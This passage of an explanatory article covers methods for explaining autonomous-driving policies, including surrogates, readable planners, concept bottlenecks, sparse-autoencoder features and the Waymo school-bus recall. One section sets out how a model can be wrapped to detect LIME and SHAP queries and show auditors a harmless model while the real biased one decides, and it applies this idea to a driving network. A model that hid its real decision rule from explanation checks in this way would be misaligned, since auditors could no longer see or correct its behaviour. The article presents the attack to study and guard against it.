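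The explanation depends heavily on which desires are listed. In one recorded scene, another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. When Montese and colleagues queried the graph for the purpose of braking, the answer was to change lanes to the left, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious purpose, avoiding a collision, was not on the list. They acknowledge this and plan to add more desires.

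### Missing information and a human driver

The map that comes with nuScenes has no traffic-light colours, so the graph shows that a light is ahead but not whether it is red. Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. When they attributed an intention to stop at a light, the car fulfilled it 83.6% of the time, and they explained most of the remaining cases as green lights. In this graph, a driver who always stops at red and never at green would appear to stop unpredictably. Similarly, if the toy car's graph left out day and night, it would average over the two and give a probability of braking in place of the policy's fixed 15 m rule.

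The graph for night drives never shows an intention to stop at a stop sign or an intention to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest limits in the car's vision, labelling errors, or night drives in areas without stop signs. Under their definitions, braking or stopping near a stop sign fulfils the desire to stop, and any other action fulfils the desire to ignore the sign, so a moving car near a stop sign must be doing one or the other. Since neither intention appears, the night data almost certainly contain no labelled stop sign that the car approached without a traffic light also being present. The result therefore reflects the dataset's coverage rather than how anyone drives at night.

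The bigger problem is that Montese and colleagues write of explaining an autonomous vehicle's decisions, but the cars were "driven non-autonomously by expert drivers", according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), a later review of the dataset. Captions in Montese's earlier thesis on the same work, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2024), refer more accurately to "driver intentions". The graph therefore describes human driving in two cities, one with left-hand traffic. The sample of driving is also unusual, since Caesar and colleagues hand-picked the scenes for being interesting.

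This graph was built from human driving, so it demonstrates a method but does not explain a learned driving policy. Someone could apply the method to a policy by recording drives in which the policy was in control. Anyone who builds a surrogate from public data first needs to check who or what was driving. People also drove the cars for nuPlan, and Karnchanachari and colleagues note that most comparable datasets mix manual and automated driving. With a real policy, an analyst could also test the graph's predictions by running the network in new states, which is impossible here because the original drivers are no longer available.

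### The case for surrogates

Despite these limits, a surrogate predicts what the network will do in every state, which explanations of single decisions do not. If a tree contains the rule "at night, brake below 15 m", an engineer can test the rule by running the network at 20 m/s in the dark with an obstacle 30 m ahead. A surrogate is most useful as a source of predictions to test on the network.

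Surrogates can also help people anticipate a machine's behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree with DAgger and had a language model put the checks leading to a single decision into plain words. In a simulated rescue task, a robot moving east might be exploring or going to clear rubble. The tree for an exploring robot checks mainly for unexplored rooms, while the tree for a rubble-clearing robot checks for rubble. People who received these explanations predicted the robots' next actions more accurately.

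The conditions in a tree are still a guess at what the network uses. If street lamps come on whenever it gets dark in the logged drives, a tree for the toy car could test for lit lamps instead of darkness and have the same fidelity. On an unlit country road at night, the tree would wrongly predict that the car follows its daytime rule.

The strongest argument for trees is that a solver can prove properties of them. Bastani and colleagues measured how long it took to find how far a Pong state could change before the action changed. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

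In a simpler version of Pong, they tried to prove that a 31-node tree, which had scored perfectly in ordinary play, would never miss the ball. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. They added one rule to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the revised tree never loses.

That proof covers the tree and the solver's model of the game. It would cover a car's behaviour if the tree drove the car, but it does not automatically cover a network that the tree imitates. The original network did not make the mistake near the edge of the screen, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it could have other faults they had no way of finding. A surrogate and the policy it imitates can therefore have different flaws.

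Fidelity can in principle connect the two. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of the states they visit, the chance that they disagree at least once in H steps is at most H · ε. The network's probability of a collision is therefore at most

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

For the drones, the verified collision probability was 0.3%, H was 200 and ε was 2.1%, which gives an upper limit of 4.2. This limit is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Fidelity would have to be at least 99.995% for the second term to add no more than one percentage point over 200 steps, which is only 20 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second.

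Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves through 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the tree's 0.3%. This is good evidence that the networks rarely collide from the random starting positions tested, but it comes from simulating the networks and would be just as strong without the tree.

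## Policies whose own structure can be read

If the tree itself drives the car, there is no network for it to disagree with. Such a structural model is the function the car runs, and it has the form

π(s) = g(h(s))

Here h turns the state into named quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle or whether a light is red, and g is a rule, tree or sum that turns those quantities into an action. Any correct conclusion a reader draws from g about how the quantities lead to the action holds in every state, including states no car has been in.

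If the toy car's computer ran its two braking rules exactly as written, an engineer could find the night fault without a test drive. Putting 20 m/s into the night rule shows that it leaves the car 15 m to brake when it needs 40 m. But the guarantee covers only g. If h classifies dusk as night, or estimates that an obstacle 30 m away is 50 m away, g still correctly describes how the car acted on those values, and the car may crash.

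### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for building such models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which deals mainly with criminal justice and medicine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation model cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use it and discard the black box.
2. It is therefore wrong for some inputs, and its users cannot tell which. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
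3. Even where the two models agree, the explanation may rely on different features from the black box.
4. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.
5. In most high-stakes applications, people can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
6. They should therefore do that instead of explaining a black box.

The first premise is close to true by definition for surrogates, but it doesn't cover every post-hoc explanation. For example, the region of unchanged action that STACHE computes is exact, even though it can't be used to drive a car. Rudin also criticizes explanations of single decisions, mainly for leaving out too much. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same on the same photograph.

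Rudin's example for the third premise is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that tests for lit street lamps when the toy car responds to darkness is wrong in the same way.

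Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. When Rudin worked to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data. Both problems use tables of meaningful features, which a camera image does not provide. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that "interpretable" is harder to define there. The counterexample is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical heads or feathers from its training images, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from.

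Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Rudin proposes, as a theory rather than a proven result, that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. In driving, R would also contain models that behave very differently in rare states, because ε limits only the average error. On fast roads at night, one model might brake properly while another waits until 15 m. This supports Rudin's conclusion in one way, because an engineer who picks a readable model can at least find out which kind it is.

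The search for simple models has a cost of its own. Rudin describes algorithms that minimise

error(f) + λ · size(f)

where size is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. If fast night driving makes up 0.5% of the data, a rule for it can never earn its place, even if the car gets every one of those states wrong without it. Designers could weight errors by how much harm they cause, but they would have to know about the danger first.

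Rudin declines to give one definition of "readable" because it depends on the field and on who is reading. Usually the model's form must be constrained in some way, such as having few rules or an output that can only rise as a given input rises. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and few driving policies would stay within that limit. The drone trees with 1,800 questions are structural if they fly the drones, but they are hard to read.

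### Costs that choose a trajectory

Some driving networks keep a readable last step by scoring possible paths. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe one that they first presented in 2019. Their network takes laser scans and a detailed map, and outputs a grid of costs for each of several moments over the next three seconds. The planner generates many paths the car could physically follow, adds up the costs of the cells each path would pass through, and picks the cheapest:

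s* = argmin Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the car's position at moment t and cₜ is the cost grid for that moment. No one can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so Zeng and colleagues trained the network to make the human driver's path cheaper than randomly generated ones. The required gap was larger for paths further from the human's, and larger again for paths that hit a vehicle or ran a red light.

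In tests on recorded drives, 0.78% of the planner's paths would have hit another vehicle within three seconds, compared with 1.72% for a network that imitated drivers directly and 2.21% for the same planner with a handmade cost function. The imitation network stayed closer to the human driver's path, with an average error of 1.92 m after three seconds, compared with 2.35 m for the planner.

The sum shows exactly why the planner chose one path over another. If the path to the left had a higher cost, the grid shows where and when. But it doesn't show what caused the cost, which could be a cyclist, a kerb or a shadow in the laser data. The network also outputs boxes around the vehicles it detects, but these come from a parallel branch and the planner never uses them, so a box around a car is no evidence that the car affected the choice of path. Training the network to detect vehicles hardly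 changed the collision rate, which was 1.40% with this training and 1.42% without it when neither version had the extra penalty for breaking traffic rules.

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, raise this objection and propose a planner, P3, that has to use its own predictions. Its network estimates the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will occupy each patch of ground over the next five seconds, with separate estimates for oncoming, parked and hidden traffic. The safety cost of a path τ is then

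Σₜ Σ_c [ w_c · o_c(τ, t, 0) + w_cv · o_c(τ, t, λ) · v(τ, t) ]

For each moment t and class c, o_c is the highest occupancy probability under the car, and the version with λ adds a safety margin around the car. The first term penalises driving through places that may be occupied, and the second penalises higher speed v near them. Other named costs cover red lights, lane boundaries, comfort and progress along the route. P3 learns the weights w from human driving.

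Suppose the toy car's two weights are 100 and 2, and carrying on at 20 m/s would take it through a spot where a pedestrian may be standing, with probability p. The cost of carrying on is p × (100 + 2 × 20) = 140p. Braking avoids the pedestrian but has a discomfort cost of 25. The car therefore brakes whenever p is above about 18%, and this counterfactual is exact. If the network gives p = 30% by day and 15% at night for the same pedestrian, the car brakes by day and drives on at night. The readable part shows that the car drove on because p was low, but explaining why darkness halved p requires examining the network.

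P3 also had the fewest collisions in a comparison on recorded drives:

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Collisions within 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | Directly from sensor features | 12.29% |
| Car-following rule | Handwritten rule | 8.73% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Learned cost grid | 5.22% |
| PLT, an earlier planner | Named costs, trained separately from perception | 2.94% |
| P3 | Named costs, trained with perception | 1.78% |

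This is good evidence that readable planners don't have to drive worse, but it doesn't establish that readability caused the improvement. Sadat and colleagues point out that P3 also makes smoother predictions over time and checks the whole area under the car, whereas the learned cost grid checks only the car's centre point.

### Rules at the wheel

The car-following rule in the table is a fully readable controller that keeps to the lane, holds a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and treats a red light as a stopped vehicle. In earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, it crossed a solid yellow line within three seconds in 0.64% of cases, compared with 2.99% for their learned planner, but it had three times as many collisions. It handles the situations its designers wrote rules for, which do not include a car cutting across from the side.

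A decision tree extracted from a network, such as one produced by VIPER, can also replace the network as the driving policy. Once it does, how closely it matches the network no longer matters for safety.

A reader can understand a rule correctly and still not know what the car will do over several seconds. Suppose the toy car makes ten decisions a second and keeps its speed whenever it isn't braking. Under its day rule, a car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s brakes in pulses and stops about half a metre away. A reader of the rule might instead expect it to start braking at 60 m and stop after 40 m, with 20 m to spare. The pulses occur because each braking decision slows the car a little and reduces the margin v²/10 + v − d by half a metre. After four of them the car is down to 18 m/s and the margin is back to zero, so it releases the brakes. One step at 18 m/s then raises the margin by 1.8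 m, and the car brakes again.

The rule is fully visible, and a few lines of arithmetic or a short simulation would expose the problem. If other road users are involved, the simulation also needs a model of how they will react, which the car's own rules do not contain. Sadat and colleagues ran P3 in 80 simulated scenes where one or two previously hidden vehicles appeared and did not give way. It collided in 9.8% of runs, compared with 18.5% for a version that predicted each vehicle's path separately. On recorded drives, the two versions' collision rates had been much closer, at 1.78% and 2.21%. Both versions choose paths by named costs, but an engineer could not have predicted from the costs or the recorded drives how much their collision rates would differ in these harder scenes.

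### A circuit of 19 neurons

Another approach is to make the deciding part of the network very small. Neural circuit policies, which researchers in Austria and the United States introduced in 2020 for keeping a car in its lane, use ordinary convolutional layers to reduce the camera image to 32 numbers. A circuit of 19 artificial neurons with 253 connections then computes the steering. Its wiring loosely follows the nervous system of a small worm, with signals passing from sensory inputs through two intermediate layers to a motor neuron. The activity y of each neuron changes over time according to

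dy/dt = −(1/τ + f) · y + f · A

where f grows with the neuron's input, A is the level towards which the input pushes it, and τ sets how slowly the activity fades when there is no input. The neuron's effective response time is τ / (1 + τf), so a strong input makes it react faster. With τ = 1 second and f = 4 per second, for example, it responds in about 0.2 seconds.

An engineer can plot the activity of all 19 neurons during a drive and look for ones that become active on left-hand bends, which is impossible to do by eye with a million neurons. But the neurons have no names until someone assigns them from such plots. The circuit also has memory, so the same image can lead to different steering depending on the previous few seconds. Its 32 inputs come from convolutional layers that are no more readable than PilotNet's. The circuit's small size makes it easier to study, but its equations don't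 come with meanings, unlike the equations for P3's costs.

### Named concepts between the camera and the action

In a concept bottleneck policy, engineers decide in advance what the intermediate values mean. They label training scenes with concepts such as "close to cyclist", and one part of the network learns to predict these labels. The part that chooses the action receives only the predictions, so a person can change a predicted concept, rerun that part and see exactly how the action changes.

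In September 2026, *Nature* published the most realistic test of this idea so far, by researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, fits into the middle of an existing planner. It converts the planner's internal values into concepts, and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a trajectory, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers trained it on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. While the car is driving, a display inside it shows which concepts are active.

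The researchers also trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's decisions, which makes it partly a surrogate. When the planner with CW-Net inside drives the car, CW-Net's concepts are part of the running system, but they do not explain with certainty what the original planner would have done. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. This answers the worry about accuracy fairly well, but two planners with the same score can still act differently in a particular state.

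Researchers tested CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver, on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. They used an older experimental planner with known gaps. In one test the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

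This explanation is useful because it accurately reported that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle, even though the space was empty. A caption written to sound plausible would probably have mentioned the cone. But the concept does not explain why the planner made this error. Tomov attributes it to the training data, a diagnosis that concerns the step from sensors to concepts, which the display does not show.

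In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner had not, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist and that a separate emergency system had braked. The car therefore braked for a reason outside CW-Net, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. An investigator would also need the emergency system's records.

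In larger online studies based on real situations from Las Vegas, non-experts who saw CW-Net's concepts also predicted the car's behaviour significantly better, MIT News reports. The track tests are more like case studies. They involved surprising situations and a planner with known faults, so they show that the display can correct a wrong belief, but not how often it would do so in a robotaxi with a better planner.

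Concept bottlenecks have a known weakness called information leakage, where the network uses its concepts to pass on other information. In an earlier MIT News article, De Santis, a researcher on these models, warns that a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". This can happen because a concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the later part of the network receives all its decimals. Suppose "obstacle ahead" is 0.91 on dark roads and 0.97 on bright ones, and the toy car has learned to brake late below 0.95. The display shows "obstacle ahead" both times. The step from concepts to action is still exactly what the car runs, but the label omits the information about lighting that the number also carries.

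Engineers can check for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and testing whether the car drives differently. A change in behaviour isn't proof of leakage, since the unrounded values may also reflect uncertainty about whether an obstacle is there. Leakage is more likely when the list has too few concepts, because the network can often drive better by using the concept values to carry information the list leaves out.

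### Features found inside a trained network

Most driving networks on the road have no concept layer. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tried to find concepts in two trained research models, GTRS and iPAD. Both models score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

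Just before the scoring step, each candidate trajectory has a list of numbers, x, that summarises the scene and the proposed path. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite x as a combination of features. An encoder E computes how active each feature is, z = E(x), and keeps only the k most active ones. A dictionary D then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Dz. Training minimises the difference between the two:

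‖x − D·E(x)‖²

Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to stand for something more specific than an ordinary neuron does. Motzkus and Bernhard put the autoencoder into GTRS so that the heads received x̂ instead of x, and compared the driving scores. The score combines the parts listed above, and higher is better.

| Features (active at once) | Variance of x preserved | Driving score |
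|---|---|---|
| None, original GTRS | – | 0.524 |
| 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 (64) | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.552 |

A version can reconstruct x well and still drive differently from the original model. The 128-feature version preserved more of x than the 64-feature version but drove much worse, presumably because the 2% of x it lost mattered to the scoring heads. One 1,024-feature version drove better than the original model without anyone changing a feature. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the 256-feature version, partly because it represented the car's own speed, acceleration and route command most clearly.

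The researchers named features mainly by collecting the recorded scenes that activated each one most strongly and looking for what those scenes had in common. For example, several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. The researchers also removed parts of the input. Removing the rear camera did not affect the features in iPAD at all, so that model apparently does not use information about what is behind the car.

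To connect features to heads, they used circuit analysis. A quick calculation based on gradients first picks out the features that probably matter to head h. For each of these, the exact test replaces the feature's value with its average over the dataset and measures how much the head's output changes:

effect of feature i on head h = average of | f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its mean) |

The analysis discards weak effects, and the remaining links form the circuit.

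The circuit for the "car ahead" features showed that one of them, feature 58, unexpectedly influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain this as a learned correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light. The feature's influence is causal, because changing the feature changes the score, but it reflects a correlation between cars and traffic lights in the training data. A policy that relies on this correlation could misjudge a light when the road ahead is empty.

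The strength of this finding depends on whether feature 58 is named correctly. The feature might instead represent "queue at a junction", in which case its link to traffic lights would make sense. Removing the car from the images, as Manalu and colleagues did for driving VLAs, would help to test this. The practical effect was also small in these tests, where GTRS with the autoencoder already scored 0.999 out of 1 on traffic lights.

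Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed to have a harmful influence on several heads. The results below are for GTRS with the 256-feature autoencoder.

| Measure | All features on | Three switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rose well above the original model's 0.524 without any retraining. The car drove more cautiously, making less progress but colliding and leaving the road less often. However, Motzkus and Bernhard do not report switching off three other features for comparison, and the choice of autoencoder alone changed the score by up to 0.134. The experiment therefore shows that these features affect driving, but it is weaker evidence that anyone understands what they represent. The scores also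 come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, which Motzkus and Bernhard class as open-loop.

The method is still post-hoc, even though it works on the network's own internal values. Motzkus and Bernhard trained the autoencoder after the policy was finished, and nothing in GTRS's training required its features to match human concepts. The reference data also affect every stage of the method, determining which features the autoencoder learns, which scenes people look at when naming them, and which average value replaces a feature in the circuit test. NAVSIM contains many frames from the same drives, and some versions of the autoencoder seemed to memorise particular drives instead of learning general features. If the data contain no fast driving at night, a feature that everyone calls "car ahead" could respond to something else in those conditions, and its strongest examples would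 not show this.

A carmaker could leave the autoencoder in the car permanently. Its features would then be part of what the car runs, as CW-Net's concepts are, although their names would still be guesses from the reference data. If an investigator adds the autoencoder only after a crash, the resulting model is a slightly different policy from the one that was driving, so they would first have to check that it chooses the same trajectory in the moments before the collision.

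## How explanations go wrong outside the cases they were tested on

An explanation can match a policy in every tested state and still be wrong about others. Sometimes a wrong explanation can pass the same tests as the right one. In other cases, the policy learned the wrong thing, the explanation method queried states that never occur, or the software changed after the tests.

### Three explanations for the same 15 m

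Suppose an engineer tests the toy car in a dark car park, always at 5 m/s, and finds that it brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 15 m. At least three explanations fit these tests. The car could be braking at a fixed distance of 15 m, at the distance it travels in three seconds, or at twice its daytime braking distance of 7.5 m.

| Explanation | At 5 m/s, brakes below | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
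|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 15 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| Three seconds' travel | 15 m | 30 m | 60 m |
| Twice the daytime distance | 15 m | 40 m | 120 m |

Only the fixed distance is correct, but a million more tests at 5 m/s would not show this, because all three explanations would keep a fidelity of 100%. An engineer who has to choose might well prefer twice the daytime distance, since a sensible designer would want extra caution in the dark.

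### A cue that accompanies the real reason

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did. It can lead to causal confusion, where the policy learns to respond to a cue that accompanied the driver's reason for acting instead of the reason itself. In a standard example, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions extremely well.

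At ten frames a second, a minute of driving with one four-second stop has 600 frames. A network that brakes whenever the brake light is already on matches the driver in all but two of them, the frame where the driver starts braking and the frame where the driver releases the brake. It is therefore right 99.7% of the time on the recording. When the network drives the car itself, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied and only the network can apply them.

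An explanation tested on the same recording can easily fail to show that the network relies on the dashboard light. A surrogate that uses only speed and distance would probably indicate that the network brakes for nearby obstacles, because the light is on in the frames where obstacles are near. A heatmap might show a bright patch over the dashboard, which would at least raise suspicion. An engineer can test whether the network depends on the light by editing it out of the frames and leaving the obstacle in.

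The car's own recent motion is a more realistic cue of this kind, since a car that was slowing a moment ago is usually still slowing. Song and colleagues trained models that planned just as well without cameras and followed a falsified motion history, which looks like causal confusion.

### Queries that no road would produce

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this, because the altered copies often look quite different from real data. The developer wraps the real model f in a second one:

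e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here ψ is a harmless model used only to respond to the explanation method's queries. To build the part that selects which model to use, Slack and colleagues altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the altered records from the originals.

The tests of the attack used three datasets about people. The original models decided purely by race or, for the credit data, by gender. The harmless model used a meaningless invented feature or, for the credit data, loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation, and how often the wrapped model made the same decision as the original on real records.

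| Dataset | LIME fooled | Same decisions | SHAP fooled | Same decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME was clearly easier to fool than SHAP. The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the model's real decisions, and it worked less often when the harmless model used two features, succeeding in 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. The credit SHAP assigns to features has to add up to a set total, which tends to spread it over several features and makes it harder to hide one completely. The attack also depends on recognising the altered records reliably.

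A carmaker could use Slack and colleagues' method to build a driving network that recognises the grey patches LIME puts over a picture. The network could then apply the toy car's sound daytime rule to those pictures and still use the 15 m rule on real nights. Slack and colleagues did not test a driving network.

The same problem can arise without dishonesty, and this is probably the more common risk in driving. LIME's grey patches, like the grey boxes in masking tests, produce scenes unlike any real road, and the network's output on those scenes may have little to do with how it drives. Anyone using these methods should therefore look at the altered pictures as well as the heatmap.

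### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Realistic queries would not solve every problem with SHAP. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from its output. The theorem concerns "what if" questions, such as whether a car would brake harder if the obstacle were slightly closer. It covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is complete if its attributions φⱼ always satisfy

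Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the reference states

A method is linear if, whenever the output is the sum of each feature's separate effect, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Suppose two policies set the brakes anywhere from 0 to 1 based only on the distance to an obstacle. The reference state is an obstacle 100 m away, where neither policy brakes. At 20 m, both brake at 0.5. If the obstacle comes a little closer, policy A brakes harder and policy B eases off. Completeness requires the attribution for distance to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both policies, so we cannot tell from it which policy is in the car. The same problem occurs in policies with more features because, by linearity, adding separate effects for speed and light does not change the attribution for distance.

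Suppose an investigator sees only the attribution, which is the same for A and B, and has to decide between the two policies. Whatever method they use, they will answer "B" with the same probability h in both cases. They are right about A with probability 1 − h and right about B with probability h. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the investigator does no better than by tossing a coin.

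Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever two assumptions hold:

- The feature can vary over some interval around its actual value, and the reference states include values outside the interval that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the explained state with suitable behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

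The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. Some SHAP explanations may still be correct, and someone who knows more about how the network was trained may be able to do better than chance. But the problem also occurs outside contrived pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods can fail on average on eight standard datasets.

The theorem does not apply to some methods. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect everywhere, so an attribution can show the direction of that effect. The gradient at 20 m correctly distinguishes A from B, but only for very small changes in distance. The most dependable option is to run the policy repeatedly. An investigator who wants to know what the car does at 18 m can run it with the distance set to 18 m. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this over interpreting an attribution. It requires access to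 the policy, and the results cover only the distances tried.

### States the car reaches by driving

A surrogate can match the policy perfectly on recorded drives and still disagree with it constantly once the policy is driving the car. Suppose an engineer fits a surrogate to the toy car's daytime rule and gets the braking distance wrong by half a metre. The policy brakes when its margin (v²/10 + v − d) is above 0, and the surrogate brakes when the margin is above 0.5. They disagree only in the narrow band between 0 and 0.5.

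A careful human driver who starts braking 60 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s never enters this band, because the margin is zero when braking starts and then falls. The surrogate and the policy therefore agree in every frame of that recording. When the policy drives, it brakes in pulses that keep returning its margin to zero, so it passes through the band once per pulse. As a result, the surrogate disagrees with the policy on about one in five decisions at 20 m/s and about one in three at 10 m/s.

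Half a metre makes little difference to safety here. The example is worrying because the recording contains no sign of the disagreement, and because policies generally spend more time near their own decision boundaries than one would expect from a human driver's log.

### Ways to test further out

Engineers usually test a model on a randomly held-out share of the data, which has the same mix of conditions as the rest. Holding out a whole condition, such as night driving or one city, is a harder test. A surrogate fitted to the toy car's daytime driving would fail this test if the night data were held out. Even this method cannot test a model on conditions that nobody recorded.

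Engineers can also search for disagreement. An efficient way is to take several explanations that fit the data and find a state where their predictions differ. For the three explanations of the 15 m, one such state is a night test at 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead. The toy car carries on, but two of the three explanations predict that it brakes. Dhurandhar and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they concentrate queries where an explanation fits worst. A disagreement found this way is conclusive if the state is realistic. Finding none proves much less, because the search may have missed the states where disagreement occurs.

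A formal proof covers every state in a stated region, including those nobody has tried. For example, at ten decisions a second, the toy car at night may travel up to v/10 metres past the 15 m mark before it brakes. It therefore stops in time if

v²/10 ≤ 15 − v/10

which holds for every speed up to 11.7 m/s. The proof assumes a stationary obstacle, brakes that act immediately, and sensors that register the obstacle before it is 15 m away. For camera networks, provable regions have so far been tiny, as with the small changes in brightness that VeriX allows.

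A detector of unfamiliar input can mark roughly where an explanation's validity region ends, though it does not widen that region. It compares each new state with the data used to test the explanation and flags states that look too different. Slack and colleagues built a classifier of this kind to hide a biased model, but an honest analyst could use one to discard unrealistic queries.

Detectors can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. If the test data contain plenty of slow driving at night and fast driving by day, a detector that checks speed and light separately will accept 20 m/s at night. To catch this, it has to check them together, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

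### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose an analyst tests an explanation in 300 night states and it predicts the policy's action correctly every time. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If 300 tests produce no failures, the analyst can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/N after N tests without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 tests without a failure.

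The limit applies only to night states drawn the same way as the 300. If the 300 came from slow streets, the limit does not cover motorways. Like a fidelity score, it can also hide errors in a rare subset, so an analyst who cares about fast night driving has to draw 300 states from it.

The tests must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames cover 30 seconds of driving and probably show the same street and obstacle, so they are closer to one test than to 300. If the analyst revises the explanation after a failure, the revised version has to be tested on 300 new states, because it was adjusted to fit the old ones.

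### A software update and the school buses

These tests apply only to the version of the software they were run on. After an update, an explanation can become false even if the update didn't change the part of the system it describes. Waymo says an update of this kind led to its school-bus recall.

Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past its extended stop arm.

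Waymo gave its diagnosis that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

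According to the filing, the fault appeared only with that release. An accurate account of the yielding features written in July, including how they behaved around school buses, would have been wrong once the release was widely deployed in mid-September. The same applies to a safety record. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release. The safety engineer Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, those miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the new release would behave around school buses.

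Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when the fix was fully deployed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so opening it is not a finding that the fix failed.

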